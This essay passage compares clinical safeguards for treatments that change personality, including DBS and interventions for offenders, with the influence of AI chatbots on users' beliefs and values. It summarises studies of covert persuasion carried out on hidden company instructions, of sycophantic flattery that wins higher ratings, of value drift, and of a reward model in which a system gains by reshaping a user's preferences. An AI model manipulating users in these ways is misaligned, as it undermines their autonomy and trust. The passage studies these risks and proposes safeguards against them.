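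In *Sell*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that judges deciding whether to medicate a defendant so he can stand trial should consider whether the drug will "diminish the ability to express emotions", but that such effects were "not necessarily relevant when dangerousness is primarily at issue". Emotional numbness that matters a good deal at trial, where jurors will see it, may therefore count as only one more side effect when a prison doctor medicates the same man for safety.

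The courts have some reason for this. Successful treatment of psychosis changes what a patient believes and fears, so counting every such change as an injury would make recovery an injury. Judges are also badly placed to decide whether the treated or untreated state is the authentic one. But they could ask whether the patient has lost particular things, such as his enjoyment of music, his feelings for his children or his ability to do the work he cares about. A court order could require staff to check for these losses after a month and try a lower dose if they find any.

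### Changing an offender in exchange for release

Some treatments are meant to change the traits behind a crime. Doctors in Europe and the United States already give some sex offenders drugs that reduce testosterone to pre-adolescent levels. Researchers have also tried to reduce aggression by passing a weak current through the scalp and, in a few patients, by using DBS. In *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders*, Tesink (2025) expects that courts would offer such treatments in exchange for a shorter sentence or early release. As with Sean's naltrexone injections, an offender might accept mainly to get out of prison.

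Tesink's main concern is whether an offender treated with DBS would still deserve the rest of his sentence. Suppose Marcus is serving ten years for several violent assaults. In his second year he accepts DBS, and within weeks he is calmer and more moved by other people's pain. Tesink relies on Parfit's view that responsibility for a past act depends on how strongly a person is psychologically connected to whoever did it. The treatment has weakened Marcus's connections to the man who committed the assaults, and has changed the aggression and lack of empathy that helped make him blameworthy. Most penal systems accept that punishment shouldn't exceed what the offender is to blame for, so eight more years may now be too many.

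On Parfit's account, though, Marcus keeps nearly all his connections to his earlier self, including his memories of the assaults. Tesink answers that losing a few connections can matter a great deal if blame depends on them. But people blame Marcus for what he did with the self-control he had at the time, and giving him more later doesn't change that, just as a drunk driver isn't less to blame once he is sober. If anything, Marcus is now better able to understand what he did to his victims.

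Tesink considers the objection that blame is fixed at the time of the crime, and replies that the punishment would still fall partly on the wrong person. This reply again depends on the general loss of connections, which is small in Marcus's case. The reply would be much stronger for an offender whose treatment had erased most of his memories and attachments. Tesink also rejects the objection that an engineered change isn't real reform. Some offenders have tried for years to control their tempers through therapy, and may regard a calmer temperament as fully their own.

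Another reason to shorten Marcus's sentence is that he may no longer need to be in prison if the main purpose of keeping him there is to protect the public. Parole boards already consider this, but they are used to gradual change and may distrust a man who became gentle in a month. Postponing the treatment until the end of his sentence would avoid excessive punishment, but Tesink points out that it would deny help to prisoners who hate their own violent impulses.

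A board might instead release Marcus on condition that he keeps the stimulator on. It would then have to decide what to do if he asked, with full capacity, to have it switched off. Sending him back to prison would punish him for a medical decision, but leaving him free might put other people in danger. The board should therefore agree with him on what it would do before the surgeons operate.

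## Clinical safeguards and how far they apply to AI that changes values

Most clinical safeguards depend on preparing for a change while the patient can still judge it by his current values. Marcus and his parole board, for example, know before the operation that the stimulator may change him, so they can agree in advance what will happen if he wants it turned off. Chatbots can also alter what people believe and want, but usually without such preparation.

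### Safeguards in the clinic

If nobody writes down what a patient values before treatment, everyone has to rely on memory afterwards. Merner and colleagues in Cleveland avoided this by asking patients before DBS which three traits they most feared losing. Their measure was fairly reliable. Patients' average ratings at six months correlated strongly with those at twelve (0.83), and patients' and care partners' ratings tended to change together. This is good evidence that a clinic can track valued traits, but not that tracking them helps patients. A fuller record would also list goals and values, because a patient can keep a trait and stop caring about it.

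A patient may not notice his impulsiveness, so somebody who knows him well should be ready to report it. In *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, Hurley (2024) proposes an exercise in which the patient and caregiver each write down how they see the patient's personality and identity before surgery. If the caregiver later thinks the patient has changed, they can go back to what they wrote. The exercise is still only a proposal. Researchers have found that relatives notice changes patients don't report, but they haven't shown that involving relatives in this way leads to better decisions.

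Telling patients before they consent that their personality may change protects them from getting a result they didn't agree to, as happened to Graham. Torres Díaz and colleagues recommend that consent continue after surgery, with repeated checks of the patient's capacity. They also report that people who seek DBS for depression or OCD usually have intact capacity, so the best reason to repeat the checks is the treatment's possible effects, not the diagnosis. Doctors can overdo the warnings, though. Merner's team worry that talk of lost identity stigmatises people with implants and puts others off an effective treatment.

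Independent review guards against the danger that doctors, and sometimes the society around them, are wrong about what needs changing. Hurley recounts that surgeons performed lobotomies on little evidence and often left patients apathetic, aggressive or disinhibited, and that Robert Heath, an early American researcher on brain stimulation, used it to "cure" homosexuality. In England and Wales, section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983 now forbids surgeons to destroy brain tissue as a treatment for mental disorder unless the patient consents and three independent people, only one of them a doctor, certify that she understands the treatment and has agreed to it. The doctor must also certify that the treatment is appropriate. These rules are stricter than those on medication, which let doctors override some refusals. DBS isn't meant to destroy tissue, so it doesn't clearly fall under section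 57, but Scotland has brought DBS for mental disorder under similar rules of its own.

Starting with a weak current or a low dose guards against a large, irreversible change. Unwanted changes have often eased after clinicians adjusted a stimulator or lowered a dose, as with the women who lost interest in things on tirzepatide. Much of this evidence comes from case reports, and starting low helps little with a single psychedelic dose. Scheduled follow-up is meant to catch changes that develop slowly, or that leave the patient too content or too numb to complain. Torres Díaz and colleagues want it to include psychiatric and neuropsychological assessments as well as visits to the surgeon. A way to stop, such as a handset or a planned withdrawal, keeps a patient from being stuck with a change she has come to dislike. With DBS, it also lets doctors compare the decisions she makes with the stimulator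 on and off.

Someone who profits from a treatment shouldn't decide whether a patient needs more of it, because they may too readily take the patient's gratitude as proof that it worked. But an independent decision-maker won't necessarily be stricter, as the approval rates cited in *Harper* suggest.

### When someone tells a chatbot to persuade

The company that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can give it instructions the user never sees. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could have its chatbot raise political claims more subtly.

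Chatbots are good at persuading people in conversations about political questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's agreement with a British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The advantage seems to come from the volume of claims. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no bearing on whether they felt their partner had made things up.

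Much of the effect of AI persuasion wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that in a 2025 experiment with British adults, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Behaviour may also change separately from attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated.

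In all these experiments, the researchers made sure the persuasive conversation took place. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, let them get used to it for four weeks, and randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

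The main reason appears to be that the AI had few chances to persuade people. The persuasive version never mentioned basic income to 40 per cent of the people who used it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. If the instruction affected only the other 60 per cent, it moved their opinions by about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small. But when the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, a similar hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion may therefore be more dangerous on subjects that people raise themselves, such as their relationships.

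Mei changed her mind about what mattered most, and opinions about policy are not values in that sense. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to studying such values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts a participant had rated above the middle of the scale, and for strictness about those rated below it. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later.

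This sorting is a weakness, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. The comparison items mixed high and low ratings, so their average could have hidden the same drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out, but a larger study should randomise the direction of the argument. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because people rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

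### Drift that nobody ordered

A chatbot can also change people without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people prefer flattery, training will tend to produce more of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call the result social sycophancy, meaning the chatbot affirms the user's actions and self-image. They tested 11 models on posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51 per cent of cases on average, the models replied that the writer wasn't at fault.

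Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who got a sycophantic version were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. If Graham asked such a chatbot about the restaurant, he might become surer of himself and less willing to listen to his wife, and he would probably rate the chatbot highly.

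Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up than average. A few users later expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me", about sending messages that Claude had written for them.

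The researchers mostly had to infer harm from the conversations alone, so these rates indicate risk rather than how many people changed. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. That gave the team data outsiders rarely see, but it also meant the company was partly assessing its own product.

Drift can also affect whom people turn to for support. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai have tens of millions of monthly users, but ordinary chatbots also provide emotional support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI to discuss a personal issue rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Preferences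 barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift.

A person who tries something and finds it better than expected hasn't necessarily been manipulated. Some of these people may have learned, correctly, that a chatbot could help them. But they hadn't set out to want human company less. Shi and colleagues also asked only about preferences, not about whom people confided in afterwards.

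The clearest measurement of values comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026). In this study, 200 Americans gave advice on real dilemmas and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. For one dilemma, some participants first spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any value. Even so, with all three chatbots, people gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and power, and less to obligations to others. The shift was small to moderate, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI.

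Such a brief shift is very different from Mei's recovery, but it could still matter. Someone deciding whether to take a better job in a city where her partner doesn't want to live might make a lasting choice during the ten minutes when ambition seems more important than usual.

### Whose preferences should score the system

A developer might hope to solve the problem by training AI to give people what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this isn't enough if the AI can change what they want. In their model, a person's preferences are a reward function, a rule that gives each of the system's actions a score, and some actions change the rule. Over two steps, the total is:

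Total = R(first action) + R(second action)

The difficulty is deciding whose R to use. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before seeing them, Bob scores being shown the theories at −100. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores being shown them at +100. Doing nothing can count as 0.

| Whose preferences score the steps | Show theories twice | Do nothing twice | What the system should do |
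|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 = −200 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob's at the time of each step | −100 + 100 = 0 | 0 | Either, but a third step tips it towards influence |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0 | Make him a conspiracy theorist |

Scoring by Bob's final preferences applies the "thank you" theory numerically, and it is circular for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues think training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this approach. Training a recommender system on clicks is closer to the middle row, where the system accepts an early loss for later gains.

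Using Bob's starting preferences would lock in whatever he wanted at the start, even though it looks like the safest option. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. Serving starting preferences can also make a person miserable. Derek, another example character, longs to be a poet, so a system serving that wish would push him into a life he then hates.

Carroll and colleagues consider five other approaches. A system could use the preferences Bob would have developed without it, but then it could never help him improve on them. It could avoid changing his preferences at all, but that may leave it almost nothing to do. It could consider only the next step, but this wouldn't rule out clickbait, which works immediately. Its designers could pick one set of preferences as the correct one, but then they would have to settle the question in dispute. Or it could act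 only when every possible version of Bob would be at least as well off as if the system did nothing. This rule protects him from conspiracy theories, but it would often forbid helpful changes too.

The last rule could deny Mei help that most people would want her to get. Suppose she scores help with eating at −100 while she is ill and at +100 after she recovers. The arithmetic is the same as Bob's. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the same influence can look desirable when the story changes but the mathematics doesn't. To distinguish her case from Bob's, we need reasons that aren't in the scores, such as the danger to her life.

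The examples are deliberately simple and assume we know exactly what each Bob wants. Real developers don't know this, so their choice is harder.

### Which safeguards carry over

Mei's doctors have a diagnosis, so they know roughly what should change. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe, then a quarrel at work, then her marriage has no diagnosis, and there was no single moment when she agreed to let it influence her. She also cannot switch the influence off to see what she would have thought without it, because she remembers the conversations. A surgeon treats one patient at a time, but if one chatbot conversation in 10,000 seriously misled someone, a service with 100 million conversations a day would mislead people 10,000 times a day. The service's owner might also earn more the longer people kept talking to it.

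In one respect, though, a chatbot is less worrying than an electrode. The current made Graham bold without giving him any reasons, whereas a chatbot often works by giving arguments, which a user can check, reject or show to a friend. This advantage is easy to exaggerate, because few people will check 37 claims, and a chatbot can also influence them through flattery, which isn't an argument.

| Clinical safeguard | Does it carry over? | Form it might take with AI |
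|---|---|---|
| Record of values | Yes, with a privacy risk | A note the user writes and keeps |
| Naming possible change | Partly | A plain warning when conversations turn personal |
| Witness | Poorly | A friend the user chooses to consult |
| Independent review | Yes, of the system | Outside tests before and after release |
| Starting low and reversible | Partly | Shorter answers, and trials with a few users first |
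| Scheduled follow-up | Yes | Questions some weeks later about regrets and behaviour |
| Way to stop | Partly | An easy exit and deletion of the chatbot's stored notes |
| Separating profit from decision | In principle | Outsiders who choose the measures of success |

A record of values would be easy to make, since Rahman and colleagues used an ordinary questionnaire, but it could also help a company persuade the person who wrote it. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with chatbots that presented the same facts in terms of either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. Arguments that matched a participant's values were persuasive, while other arguments tended to backfire. The user, rather than the company, should therefore keep the record.

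Warning users is respectful but may not protect them much. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even when they had been told about the bias. Limiting the dose looks more promising, because Hackenburg's team considerably weakened AI's effect on attitudes by making the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person.

The safeguard that applies least well to chatbots is having a witness who can notice a change in the person. People mostly talk to chatbots in private, and Shi's participants became less inclined to confide in friends, who might notice such a change. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view. A chatbot could encourage users to talk to someone else, as Shi and colleagues suggest, but a company that wants people to use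 its chatbot more has little reason to build this in.

Follow-up is practical. A company could ask users some weeks later whether they regret acting on its chatbot's advice. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is the wrong measure, since people tend to like the answers that may harm them. The company could also randomly give large groups slightly different versions of the chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did, which clinicians can't easily do with treatments. That wouldn't give any individual an off state, but it could reveal drift across a population. Someone other than the company should choose what to measure and have the right to publish the results.

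### Change that a user asks for

A ban on all influence would make AI much less useful. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. If Colin wants to stop drinking, he could reasonably ask a chatbot to argue with him every evening, because it would help him act on a second-order desire he already has.

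The best reason for caution comes from Sharma and colleagues, who think each person must discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's may disempower her even if the aim is to help her. This seems right about hidden influence but too strict if it rules out open disagreement. People often discover what they value by arguing with someone, and a chatbot that never challenged Graham would leave him to judge his new enthusiasm without that help.

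Developers' own rules draw a similar line. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. A chatbot that secretly argued about basic income for its maker's benefit would be unacceptable under both. The rules apply less well to drift, because the chatbots in Rahman's experiment had no agenda to pursue and nothing to disclose, yet people's priorities shifted. Developers would have to measure such effects to find them.

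Requested change raises its own problem when a person's later request conflicts with an earlier one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Jessica's self-binding directive raised the same conflict, but she had lost capacity when she objected. Alice still has capacity, so the assistant should let her cancel her instruction. It could still ask her at the outset how binding she wants the instruction to be, as Washington State asks people who write psychiatric directives. She might choose a twenty-minute delay and a reminder of her reasons, in her own words.
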